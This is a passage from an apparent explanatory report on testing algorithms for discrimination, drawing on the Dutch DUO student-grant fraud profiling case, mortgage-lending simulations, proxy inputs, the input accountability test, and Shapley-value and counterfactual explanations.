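The result can also reverse depending on which students are counted. Without the "unknown" category, the shares who avoided the high-risk label in 2014 become 63% and 84%, and the ratio drops to 0.75. Holstege and colleagues leave these students out because the profile made no prediction about them. That is reasonable when testing how the points work, but a test of how the whole policy treated students with a non-European background should include the "unknown" students, because they benefited from the low priority DUO gave them.

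Sampling error did not affect the rates above, because the data covered every recipient, but it seriously limited what could be learned about who actually misused the grant. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 and found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases, or roughly 14 and 11 students. If the 2014 sample mirrored all recipients, about 85 of the students in it had a non-European background. If the true rate of misuse were 6% in this group and 3% among the rest, the difference would be only about one standard error, so a sample of this size could easily fail to show it, or show a gap where none existed.

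Splitting the data more finely, for example into young women of one ethnic origin, makes this worse. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes replacing fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule with a statistical test suited to each group's size, and reporting the smallest disparity the test could have detected. If a group is too small for the test to detect a disparity that matters, a finding of "no disparity" is very little evidence that there is none.

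The hardest choice is which differences between people to control for. A defender of the scorecard in town 1 might say that unbroken employment is a legitimate requirement, so a fair test should compare only applicants who meet it. Among these applicants, 75% of group A and 65% of group B pass, so the ratio rises from 0.62 to 0.87. If the test compares only applicants who are alike on all three criteria, the ratio is exactly 1. Any rule without a random element gives applicants with the same inputs the same score, so a test that controls for every input can never find a disparity.

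So the tester has to decide which factors are legitimate before running the test, and cannot get that decision from the statistics. Ferrara describes a method for rankings whose workings are secret. It removes the part of both the ranking and the protected characteristic that permitted factors explain, then checks whether the remainders are related. The result is unreliable if the list of permitted factors is wrong.

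Conditioning is more informative when it separates the steps of a process. Among students the profile labelled high risk in 2014, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Because these students all had the same label, this disparity must come from either the manual selection or differences between students within the high-risk group. The comparison does not show that the label was fair, and Algorithm Audit points out that the scores were already skewed.

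### When nobody has recorded who belongs to which group

All of this requires knowing who belongs to which group, and DUO had no data on migration background. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or sex. The EU's AI Act allows some use of such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is unsettled how the two laws relate.

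Linking to official statistics was the best solution available in this case. Statistics Netherlands produced totals for 1,401 groups of students, rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld any below ten, so that DUO never learned the origin of an individual. As a result, researchers could analyse only the groups for which they had requested totals. The official categories also counted students as having Dutch origin if their grandparents had migrated but their parents were born in the Netherlands, so the data cannot be used to detect any disparity that affected this group.

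Without such a link, testers have to guess. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that earlier estimates in the DUO affair were based on surnames and personal assessments. PwC used postcodes, a method Algorithm Audit had considered for its own first report and rejected as unsound.

Wrong guesses about group membership often make a disparity look smaller. Suppose groups A and B in town 1 are the same size, a tester assigns 80% of each correctly, and the errors are unrelated to who passes. The people labelled A have a selection rate of 60% and those labelled B 45%. The ratio appears to be 0.75, but it is really 0.62. If the errors are related to the result, the estimate could be off in either direction. This could happen with postcodes in the DUO case, because where a student lived also affected the score. The minister said in May 2024 that the linked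 data seemed to show a stronger distortion than PwC's study had, although the two methods were not directly comparable.

Holstege and colleagues tried a method that needs no data on protected groups at all. Their software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which results vary most. It keeps a split only if one of the two parts has at least as high a share of high-risk students as the original cluster and neither part is too small. To guard against patterns that arise by chance, the researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the remaining 20%. For 2014, without the "unknown" category, they found three clusters:

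| Cluster | Share of students | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only university students, mostly far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The software had only the profile's own three criteria to work with, so its clusters largely restate the points table. Anyone who had read that table would expect vocational students living near their parents to score highest. The cluster with the most high-risk labels also had the most students with a non-European background, which is encouraging, but this new information, shown in the last column, came from Statistics Netherlands. The researchers present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who would have to ask which protected groups a suspicious cluster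 might contain.

### Why a disparity is not yet a wrong

People who defend a rule with a disparate impact often reply that groups differ, so any useful rule will affect them differently. This is true but incomplete. American law allows a business justification, and European law permits a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A disparity alone therefore doesn't make a rule unlawful, but it does mean that the reasons for the rule need to be examined. In a case that Holstege and colleagues cite, the EU's Court of Justice considered Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers. More than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the court found indirect discrimination.

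DUO had a legitimate aim and evidence that its process worked. According to Algorithm Audit, checks under the process found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, about ten times the rate in the random samples. But these figures measure the combined effect of the profile and the manual selection, so they do not show that each criterion helped. In the random samples, age was not significantly related to misuse, and education was in 2014 but not in 2017. Only certain distances from the parents' home were consistently related to it.

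The results of home visits also offer an argument in DUO's favour. In 2014, about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. If officials had been visiting these students on weaker grounds, one would expect their rate to be lower than everyone else's. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mainly to excessive checking, which can explain the number of findings but not why a larger share of visits produced one.

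The figures still do not show that these students misused the grant more often, and Algorithm Audit concludes that the available data cannot settle the question. Staff had picked the students to visit by hand, so those visited were not typical of their group, and nobody could check whether the visits were fair. Regardless, students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

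The government stopped defending the process because it had no adequate justification for the disparity, as the minister explained in a letter to parliament of 11 November 2024, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024). The selection was not based on validated research, and nobody had properly evaluated it afterwards. A court in Overijssel had just thrown out the evidence from one student's home visit because the selection was discriminatory, and the minister expected other courts to do the same. DUO would therefore reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the process between 2012 and June 2023. This affected about 10,000 students and would cost €61 million, with just over €47 million going to the students and €14 million to administration. The minister accepted that some students who had cheated would get their money back.

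Repayments began in September 2025. In April 2026 a later minister accepted that the state was also liable for damages (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026). DUO plans to offer €2,000 plus interest to students it penalised, and €500 to about 12,000 others who had a home visit but no penalty. This is expected to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration. Two months later a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services, citing DUO as one example (Advalvas, *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude*, 2026).

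### Finding the criterion responsible

Once a test has found a disparity, the wording of the rule becomes much more useful because it gives investigators a list of possible causes. In town 1, the selection rates of groups A and B differ by 25 percentage points. If group B had group A's rate of unbroken employment and nothing else changed, its selection rate would rise from 40% to 55%. If group B instead had group A's share of people who live nearby, the rate would rise to 50%. Unbroken employment therefore accounts for 15 points of the gap and distance for 10. The degree requirement accounts for none, since degrees are equally common in both groups. The parts do not always add up to the whole gap, but the method shows which requirement the employer most needs to justify.

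Algorithm Audit did something similar for DUO's three criteria by checking how common a non-European background was at each level:

- **Education** contributed to the disparity. In 2014, 63.3% of students in lower vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university, and the profile gave vocational students higher scores.
- **Distance** also contributed. The share was about 42% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away.
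- **Age** worked the other way. Students with a non-European background tended to be older, and the profile gave older students lower scores. This offset part of the disparity but not all of it.

Someone reading only the profile could not have known that age reduced the disparity, or that distance mattered differently in different parts of the system. Among lower vocational students, the share with a non-European background was almost the same near the parents' home (57.5%) as far from it (53.5%), so distance did little to separate them by origin, though it did much more elsewhere. The minister's letter accompanying the linked data, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), attributes the overall pattern to the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents living closer to their parents on average than children without a migration background.

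Investigators could trace the disparity this far only because the profile was an explicit rule. The manual selection had no single protocol, and Algorithm Audit found it hard to establish how staff had chosen students. It could measure how much the manual selection added to the disparity, and it suspected that the instructions about students who lived near their parents contributed. But it could not determine how much of the effect came from those instructions, the exemption for student houses, or the names on the list.

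## Does checking or removing suspicious inputs settle the question?

Rotterdam changed the inputs to its fraud model four times before abandoning it. Many organisations respond to worries about discrimination in a similar way, by checking which inputs a model uses and removing any that look suspicious. Checking a model's inputs to test for discrimination is called input scrutiny.

Companies also defend their algorithms by saying that they don't use protected traits. In 2019 a man complained that the new Apple credit card had given him a credit line twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender", as Gillis recounts. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank may have been right about the outcome, but its argument was weak, because a model's other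 inputs can contain a good deal of information about sex even when sex is not an input.

### Two harmless inputs that form a proxy

Suppose a company in the suburbs interviews only applicants who own a car and live in the suburbs. In both group A and group B, half the people own a car and half live in the suburbs. In group A, everyone in the suburbs owns a car and nobody else does. In group B, owning a car and living in the suburbs are independent.

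| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Own a car | 50% | 50% |
| Live in the suburbs | 50% | 50% |
| **Both (interviewed)** | **50%** | **25%** |
| Exactly one | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 25% |

Neither input is correlated with group membership, so someone who checked them one at a time would approve both. Yet the rule selects group A at twice the rate of group B. If the company instead interviewed everyone who met at least one condition, 50% of group A and 75% of group B would pass, so the same two inputs would disadvantage group A.

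Together, the two inputs also give information about group membership that neither gives alone. Anyone who meets exactly one condition must belong to group B. If every member of group B met exactly one condition, half of each group would still meet each condition, but the two inputs together would reveal every applicant's group.

Deleting either input would remove the disparity here, but a company that checks inputs one at a time would have no reason to do so. Checking combinations quickly becomes a large task, since a model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. A pair that looks suspicious may also have little effect on the score.

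### Recovering age and race from mortgage applications

Gillis used real mortgage applications to test how much information about a protected characteristic remains in the data after a lender removes that characteristic. The applications were from 1990, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had surveyed lenders for extra details about them. Each record has more than 40 variables, including debts relative to income, credit history, loan length, and the applicant's race, sex, age and marital status.

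The records do not show who repaid, so Gillis simulated the defaults. She fitted a model of lenders' approval decisions to about fifty characteristics, leaving out race and ethnicity, and scaled the results to match a published default rate. She then used each borrower's resulting probability to assign defaults at random. Her findings about default risk therefore show how a prediction method behaves, not how often real borrowers in any group default.

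The imaginary lender trains a machine-learning model on data from 2,000 borrowers and applies it to 2,000 others. The model is either a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, or a lasso, a form of regression that keeps the inputs most useful for prediction and drops the rest.

To test whether removing age would hide it, Gillis used the remaining variables to predict whether an applicant was above or below the median age for the Boston area. She did the same for marital status. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status. A score of 0.84 means that, given a random applicant from each age group, the model would rank them correctly 84% of the time. These results do not depend on the simulated defaults, because age and marital status come from real records. Lenders who also have data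 on shopping or phone use could probably predict both more accurately.

Gillis also compared how accurately ordinary credit inputs and postcodes, the classic proxy for race in American lending, predicted whether a borrower was Black. She writes that the credit inputs were more accurate, but the printed scores are 0.79 for the credit inputs and 0.86 for the postcodes, which would support the opposite conclusion. Her description of the curves suggests that someone swapped the two numbers. Either way, a lender that deleted postcodes would still hold a lot of information about race.

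A model that could reconstruct a characteristic does not necessarily do so. Gillis thinks whether it does depends on why the characteristic helps to predict default. Race may help only because it is correlated with something the lender cannot see, such as wealth. As the lender gets better data on wealth, reconstructing race improves a model's predictions less. Age may affect repayment directly, since an older borrower is more likely to die before the loan ends. In that case, better data only makes it easier for a model to reconstruct age, even though the law restricts the use of age.

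This problem has also come up outside simulations. In 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits by removing sex, age, postcode and some other inputs from a tool that helped advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. In 2022 the Justice Department alleged that the new version still relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The company, by then called Meta, settled before any court ruled on the allegation. It agreed to stop using the tool for housing advertisements, develop a non-discriminatory alternative and pay $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), the case is part of a decade-long trend of agencies and private claimants using the courts against algorithmic discrimination.

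### Removing proxies as well

If other inputs can stand in for race, one could remove those too. Gillis removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it, then compared the predicted default risk of white borrowers with that of all others. The gap between the medians shrank but did not disappear. Part of the reduction occurred because the model had less information about everyone, so all its predictions moved closer together.

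The experiment shows that removing obvious proxies does not remove a disparity, but it does not show that the model was inferring race from the remaining inputs. Gillis did not use race to simulate the defaults, so the model could predict them without inferring race. The remaining gap could come entirely from differences in other facts about the borrowers, such as debts and credit history.

Deciding what counts as a proxy is also hard. If the term covers any input highly correlated with a protected characteristic, the lender may have to give up much of what it uses to judge risk, including income. A narrower definition, limited to inputs that have no value except as a stand-in for the characteristic, may exclude even postcodes, because local house prices affect default. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed letting lenders defend a model by showing that none of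 its inputs were close proxies for protected groups, but it dropped the provisions on algorithms from its final rule in 2020.

A stricter approach is to let companies use only inputs on an approved list. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz suggested this for insurance. Gillis tested a version in her simulation by limiting the lender to a few traditional inputs, such as income, debt relative to income and the terms of the loan. The predictions became less accurate and closer together. The approved inputs could still act as proxies for race, since many traditional credit inputs are correlated with it.

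Such a list would harm some of the people it is meant to protect. In 2010 about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had records that a standard scoring model could not use. Black and Hispanic people were more likely than others to be in these groups. A lender might approve some of them if it could consider rent payments, but a list of traditional inputs would exclude that information. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published results from Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning and nontraditional data. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with interest rates that were 16% lower on average. Upstart ran this comparison itself, and the traditional model was hypothetical, so the figures may overstate the benefit.

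### When including race reduces the gap

Removing a protected characteristic can also increase a disparity. Suppose a lender has 800 borrowers from a majority group and 200 from a minority. Half of each group have good earning prospects and a 5% chance of default, and the rest have a 15% chance, so the true average is 10% in both groups. The lender cannot see borrowers' prospects, only whether they went to college. In the majority group, everyone with good prospects went to college and nobody else did. In the minority group, discrimination in admissions kept out half of those with good prospects.

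| Predicted risk of default | Model without group membership | Model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no college | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| Minority, no college | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| Majority average | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Minority average | 11.8% | 10.0% |

The model without group membership treats a missing degree as an equally strong sign of risk for every borrower. This overstates the risk of minority borrowers, because some of them would have gone to college if not for discrimination. Including group membership lets the model give the missing degree less weight for them, and the gap in average risk disappears.

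Gillis ran an example of this kind on invented data and got a similar result. With race excluded, minority borrowers had higher predicted risks than white borrowers, and adding race narrowed the gap.

Including a protected characteristic can also widen a gap, as adding sex did for the 1,000 defendants in the earlier example. Gillis expects a similar effect wherever the characteristic is directly related to the outcome. The effect of including or removing a characteristic on a disparity is therefore hard to predict.

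A lender who wanted to include race to help minority borrowers would also face a legal obstacle, since scoring people differently by race is normally disparate treatment. As a compromise, Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed including the characteristic when fitting the model, then calculating each prediction as if everyone had the average value. In the college example this barely helps. A borrower without a degree would get a predicted risk of 14.3% (80% of 15.0 plus 20% of 11.7), regardless of group, compared with 14.1% from a model fitted without group membership.

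### Ten samples, ten lists of inputs

Even a correct list of the inputs a model uses can mislead a reader about which factors matter. Gillis and Jann Spiess found this in 2019, when they first developed the mortgage simulation. They drew ten samples from the same population and fitted a lasso to each, with more than 80 variables available. A few variables were selected consistently, but the rest of the selection varied widely from sample to sample. Yet the spread of predicted risks within each racial group looked much the same across the first three models, although their predictions differed for some individual borrowers.

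This happens because inputs overlap. The mortgage records include both housing costs relative to income and total debt relative to income, and people with high housing costs usually have high total debt. A lasso may select only one of the two, and which one can depend on chance variation in the sample. Someone who read one model might conclude that housing costs matter and total debt does not, while someone who read another might conclude the reverse. If the lender removed the selected input and refitted the model, the other could take its place with little effect on prices.

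Examining a particular model can still be useful. Once a lender has chosen a model, there is a definite list of the inputs it uses, and an investigator can change one and see how the score responds, as reporters did in Rotterdam. But the list alone cannot show that a given input causes a disparity, or that removing it would make prices more equal. Feature attributions, which divide a model's score among its inputs, have the same limitation when inputs carry overlapping information.

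American claimants may need that kind of evidence. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a disparate impact claim must fail if the claimant cannot identify a policy that caused the disparity. Identifying the policy was easier when it was a height requirement or a landlord's preference for local residents.

### Asking why an input is useful

Defenders of input scrutiny have tried to improve it by asking why an input is useful in the model, as well as what it correlates with. Prince and Schwarcz, whom Gillis quotes, reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where a neutral practice is useful to a company at least partly because of its disparate impact. A lender that relied on shopping history because it revealed customers' ages would fit this definition, but one that relied on income because borrowers repay loans from it would not, even if income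 differed between groups.

This definition distinguishes two cases that a correlation test treats as the same. In Gillis's mortgage simulation, the gap between racial groups need not be proxy discrimination, because race played no part in generating the defaults. Age could be different, since the simulated defaults depended on some demographic facts. But Gillis knows what produced the defaults only because she wrote the formula for them. Real lenders do not know exactly what causes default, so they often cannot tell how much of an input's predictive value comes from what it reveals about age or race.

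Anupam Datta and colleagues defined proxies more formally in 2017. Under their definition, a model uses a proxy if an intermediate step in its calculation is both strongly associated with a protected characteristic and influential on the result. This can catch combinations of inputs. In the example of the cars and suburbs, the step "meets both conditions" is associated with group membership and entirely determines who gets an interview, although neither input would attract attention alone. An investigator applying the definition needs the model's internal workings and data on people's protected characteristics, and must decide how strong an association or influence is too strong. Someone also has to judge whether a proxy is acceptable in its context.

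### The input accountability test

The most detailed practical defence of input scrutiny is the input accountability test, which Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2021). It builds on *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court rejected minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards. The prison could legitimately look for strong guards, but it had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job required. The test expresses this reasoning as an equation:

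height = *α* × strength + *ε*

Here *α* converts strength into expected height, and *ε* is the part of a person's height that strength does not explain. The employer estimates both from records of its existing staff, then checks whether *ε* correlates with sex. If it does, height fails the test and the employer must stop using it.

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the idea with six men and six women who apply to be guards. Four of the men and two of the women are strong enough for the job.

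| Way of selecting | Men who pass | Women who pass | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 6 | 0 | Two weak men pass and two strong women fail |
| Perfect strength exam | 4 | 2 | None |
| Muscle measurement | 4 | 2 | One weak person of each sex passes and one strong person of each sex fails |

Using height is unacceptable because its mistakes favour men. The muscle measurement is acceptable even though women pass at half the rate of men, because its mistakes fall equally on both sexes. The disparity reflects a real difference in strength between the male and female applicants.

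This is a much better question to ask about an input than whether it looks suspicious. Answering it requires more than inspection, since the employer has to measure the height, strength and sex of its staff. But the test works less well with combinations, rare outcomes and missing data.

In the car-and-suburb example, suppose that half of each group would do the job well. Car owners, suburban residents and good workers are then equally common in both groups, so the unexplained part of each input has the same average in both groups, and both inputs pass the test. The company would still interview group A at twice the rate of group B, although the groups are equally qualified. Bartlett and colleagues list interactions among inputs as a challenge in applying their test. The test would detect the disparity if the company applied it to the combination of inputs or to the final decision, but applying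 it to the final decision amounts to an outcome test that controls for people's actual ability.

In lending, the test may reject almost every input. Gillis argues that even traditional credit inputs would probably fail, which could prevent lenders from setting individual prices at all. She did not run the test on her data, but a hypothetical example shows why she may be right. Suppose group A earns $80,000 on average and group B $60,000, 4% of group A and 6% of group B default, and people who default earn $20,000 less than people who repay. The difference in default rates accounts for only $400 of the income gap between the groups (2% of $20,000). The other $19,600 counts as unexplained and is correlated with group membership, so income fails the test.

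A defender could reply that this uses the wrong target. Bartlett and colleagues treat the cash a borrower will have for repayment as a legitimate target in lending, and income is much more closely related to that cash than to default, which is rare. But a lender does not know a new applicant's future cash flow, and its past records cover only the people it approved. The result can therefore depend heavily on how the lender defines and measures the target.

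Bartlett and colleagues accept that dropping inputs may make a model less accurate. They argue that American discrimination law has long accepted this loss of accuracy, and that a ban on biased inputs encourages companies to look for better ones. In *Dothard*, the Court told the prison that it could test strength directly. That remedy works well when a direct test exists, as it does for strength, but lenders have no direct test of whether someone will repay a thirty-year mortgage.

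### Testing prices before anyone pays them

Gillis concludes that regulators should shift their attention from inputs to outcomes. Under her proposal, a regulator would test a lender's pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers before the lender used it on real ones. The regulator could keep the set secret so the lender could not tune its model to pass the test.

The regulator would then ask whether borrowers who are alike in legitimate respects get the same price, and whether the new rule increases or reduces disparities compared with existing practice. Upstart tried to answer the second question by comparing its model with a traditional one. Gillis does not set a pass mark, because people disagree about what discrimination law is for. The result would also depend on the choice of hypothetical borrowers. When Gillis and Spiess applied one prediction rule to two parts of the Boston area,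 the racial groups' predicted risks were similar in the more rural part and quite different in the county that includes the city.

The main objection in *Algorithmic Accountability* is that American law condemns unjustified ways of deciding and does not require equal results. If a disparity comes from inequality in society, adjusting a model until the results are equal may be illegal and would leave the cause untouched. This is a stronger argument against adjusting models than against testing them. Gillis's comparison of similar borrowers allows for legitimate differences. She acknowledges that deciding which differences are legitimate is a moral choice, and that a factor such as a credit score may itself reflect past disadvantage. She also warns that existing practice could become too low a standard for new lenders and suggests raising it over time.

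An outcome test can also miss disparate treatment when other inputs offset it. For example, a regulator who only counted the high-risk labels in the reporters' artificial records for Rotterdam would have missed that the model penalized people for being female.

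## What do explanation methods show about a complex model?

Reporters had to write their own tests to find out how being female changed a person's score in Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. General-purpose tools can now do similar work on almost any model. Many produce feature attributions, which are often calculated using the Shapley value, a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

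### Dividing a score among its inputs

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes how the formula applies to a model. The inputs are the team, and the amount to divide is the difference between one person's score and the average score.

1. Start with the average score, which is the best guess about a person when you know nothing about them.
2. Reveal the person's inputs one at a time, and note how far each one moves the expected score.
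3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs.
4. Average each input's movements over all the orders. This average is the input's share.

As a formula:

share of input *i* = (1/*M*!) · Σ [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *M* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all *M*! orders. *S* is the set of inputs revealed before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when you know only those inputs.

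Suppose a model scores applicants on a typing test and previous experience. It gives 40 to people with neither, 50 to those with only experience, 60 to those who only passed the test and 90 to those with both. A quarter of applicants fall into each category, so the average is 60. An applicant with both is 30 points above average, and the formula divides those points like this:

| Order | Typing test | Experience |
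|---|---|---|
| Typing test first | 60 → 75, or +15 | 75 → 90, or +15 |
| Experience first | 70 → 90, or +20 | 60 → 70, or +10 |
| **Share** | **+17.5** | **+12.5** |

The order matters because the two facts have a larger effect together than their separate effects combined. The shares always add up to the person's distance from the average. With many inputs there are too many orders to check, so software usually estimates the shares. But even exact shares can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some models an input that is irrelevant to a prediction gets a share, while a relevant one gets zero. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice.

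For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the usual calculation becomes much simpler:

share = weight × (the person's value − the average value)

The call centre's scorecard is a model of this type. The table below applies the formula to the applicant who scored 57, using invented averages for the other applicants.

| Input | Weight | This applicant | Average | Share |
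|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 20 | 1 | 0.8 | +4 |
| Years of experience | 6 | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Passed typing test | 25 | 1 | 0.6 | +10 |
| No long gap between jobs | 15 | 0 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Lives near the office | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| **Total** | | | | **−7.5** |

The score of 57 is 7.5 points below the average of 64.5. A share therefore compares a person with other applicants. Someone with three years of experience would get a share of zero for experience, even though each additional year adds six points to the score.

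### Dividing a gap between groups

Each person's shares add up to their distance from the average, so the shares can also divide a gap between two groups. An input's contribution to the gap is its average share in one group minus its average share in the other. In a linear model, this equals the input's weight times the difference between the groups' average values for that input.

Take a model with weights of 2 and 1. Group A is 0.3 higher than group B on the first input and 0.3 lower on the second:

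gap in average score = 2 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

The first input accounts for more than the whole gap, and the second offsets half of that effect. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply a similar method to men and women in a standard set of American census records. They use the Shapley formula and four related ones. Under most of these formulas, age and weekly working hours count against women in the model, while marital status counts against men.

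Explanation methods also show why the size of a feature's contribution to the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is not enough to choose a remedy. If income raises both rates but raises men's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by lowering both. If marital status instead raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence narrows the gap and raises women's rate.

Contributions can also cancel completely. If both weights in the example were 1, the contributions would be 0.3 and −0.3 and the gap would be zero, even though each input would affect the groups differently. To detect such cases, Ferrara and co-authors train a second model to predict people's group from their shares alone. If its predictions are better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups differently.

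This standard is strict. In a linear model the shares are rescaled inputs, so the second model can succeed whenever the groups differ on any input the first model uses. A typing test that one group passes more often would fail the standard, even if the job consists of typing.

Two groups can have the same average score but different selection rates. Suppose half of group A scores 50 and half scores 70, while everyone in group B scores 60. Both groups average 60, so there is no gap in averages to divide, but a cut-off of 60 selects half of group A and all of group B. Conversely, two groups with different averages have equal selection rates if everyone in both reaches the cut-off. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, therefore warns that dividing a gap in averages can neither prove nor rule out equal selection rates.

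An auditor can avoid this problem by dividing up the decisions themselves, counting each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0. The contributions from the method in *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) add up to the gap in decisions if the model makes each decision at random, using its predicted probability, but a lender that approves everyone above a fixed cut-off may have a different gap.

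Even a correct division of a gap among a model's inputs can mislead readers about what causes the gap. If women have less experience partly because they took career breaks, the contribution assigned to experience includes an effect of the breaks. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes an alternative that divides the gap among causal paths from the protected characteristic to the result. Using this method requires knowing or assuming which variables affect which others.

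### When an unused characteristic gets a share

To work out the expected score when only some inputs are known, the tool has to fill in the others, and the result depends on how it does this. Users of the software may never notice this choice. The tool can draw the missing values from all applicants, which varies the inputs independently, or from applicants who match the person on the known inputs, which keeps the correlations between inputs.

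This choice determines whether an auditor sees a proxy. Suppose an employer's model scores people only on whether they live near the office, giving 10 points to those who do and 0 to those who don't. Groups A and B are equally large, and 80% of A but only 20% of B live nearby, so the average score is 5. An applicant from group B lives far away and scores 0. The explanation of that score includes group membership, even though the model does not use it.

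If the tool varies the inputs independently, accounting for the applicant's group changes nothing, because the expected score is still calculated as if half of that group lived nearby. If the tool keeps the correlations, accounting for group first lowers the expected score from 5 to 2. Accounting for distance first lowers it to 0, and group then has no further effect. Group membership's share is the average of its effects in the two orders, −3 and 0, which is −1.5.

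| | Inputs varied independently | Correlations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group membership | 0 | −1.5 |
| Share of distance | −5 | −3.5 |
| Part of the 6-point gap between the groups credited to membership | 0 | 3 |
| Question answered | How does the model respond when this input changes? | How much does knowing this fact tell you about the score? |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. Mougan Navarro notes that SHAP, a widely used software package, varies inputs independently by default. An auditor who relies on the default will see zero for race in any model that leaves race out, however well the other inputs predict it.

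Chen and colleagues found the same difference in real data. Using records of 25,535 people, they used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict who would die within five years. Body mass index was not in the model, and its attribution was zero when they varied the inputs independently. When they kept the correlations, body mass index received a share of the attribution and the shares of the other inputs shrank.

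They also tested which version would help loan applicants. They ranked each applicant's inputs by share and set the highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the ranking that came from varying inputs independently, because the other ranking assigned shares to inputs the model ignored.

To detect bias, Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the correlations, since this can reveal that a model implicitly depends on a characteristic its developers excluded. They add that simpler tests of correlation can do this too. Such a share is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, because group membership in the example above would get the same −1.5 whether or not the employer had a good reason to prefer people who live nearby.

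Researchers disagree about which version is right in general. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for varying inputs independently. Critics reply that this tests the model on impossible people, such as an 18-year-old with twenty years of experience. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which sets an input to a value and also counts its indirect effects through other inputs. This would give an unused characteristic a share if it influenced an input the model uses, but it requires causal knowledge that an auditor may lack.

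The dispute is partly about what it means for a characteristic not to matter. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show that common fairness tests each rely on a different meaning:

| Fairness test | What must be true of the protected characteristic |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Knowing it tells you nothing about the decision |
| Equal error rates | Knowing it tells you nothing more about the decision once you know the true outcome |
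| Similar treatment of similar individuals | Changing it alone does not change the result |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing it, along with everything it causes, does not change the result |

If an explanation method varies inputs independently, a share of zero for everyone supports only the third of these statements. A company cannot use it to show that its selection rates are equal.

### Changing one fact about a person

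Auditors can use counterfactual explanations to test directly how changing an input affects a decision. They can look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, or change only the protected characteristic and see whether the decision changes, much as Collier did at St George's.

If a decision changes when only a protected characteristic is changed, that is good evidence that the model uses the characteristic directly. For example, if a woman's rejection becomes an acceptance when only "female" is changed to "male", the model treated her differently because of sex. But the test finds nothing if the characteristic is not an input. Changing the sex of every applicant to the call centre would not change any decision, although women reach the cut-off less often than men.

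Auditors could also change the facts that depend on sex, such as career breaks, but then they need a theory of how sex affects people's lives. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) cites a deeper objection by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, that some of the facts such a theory treats as effects of sex are part of what sex means in a society. It may therefore make little sense to change one and hold the others fixed.

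An auditor can learn more about groups by collecting many counterfactuals. Suppose half of each group reaches the call centre's cut-off of 60, so the selection rates are equal. The rejected members of group A all score 57 and need one more year of experience, while those of group B all score 42 and need three more. An auditor who compared only selection rates would miss this difference, which matters to anyone who plans to apply again.

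### Explanations that fit some people badly

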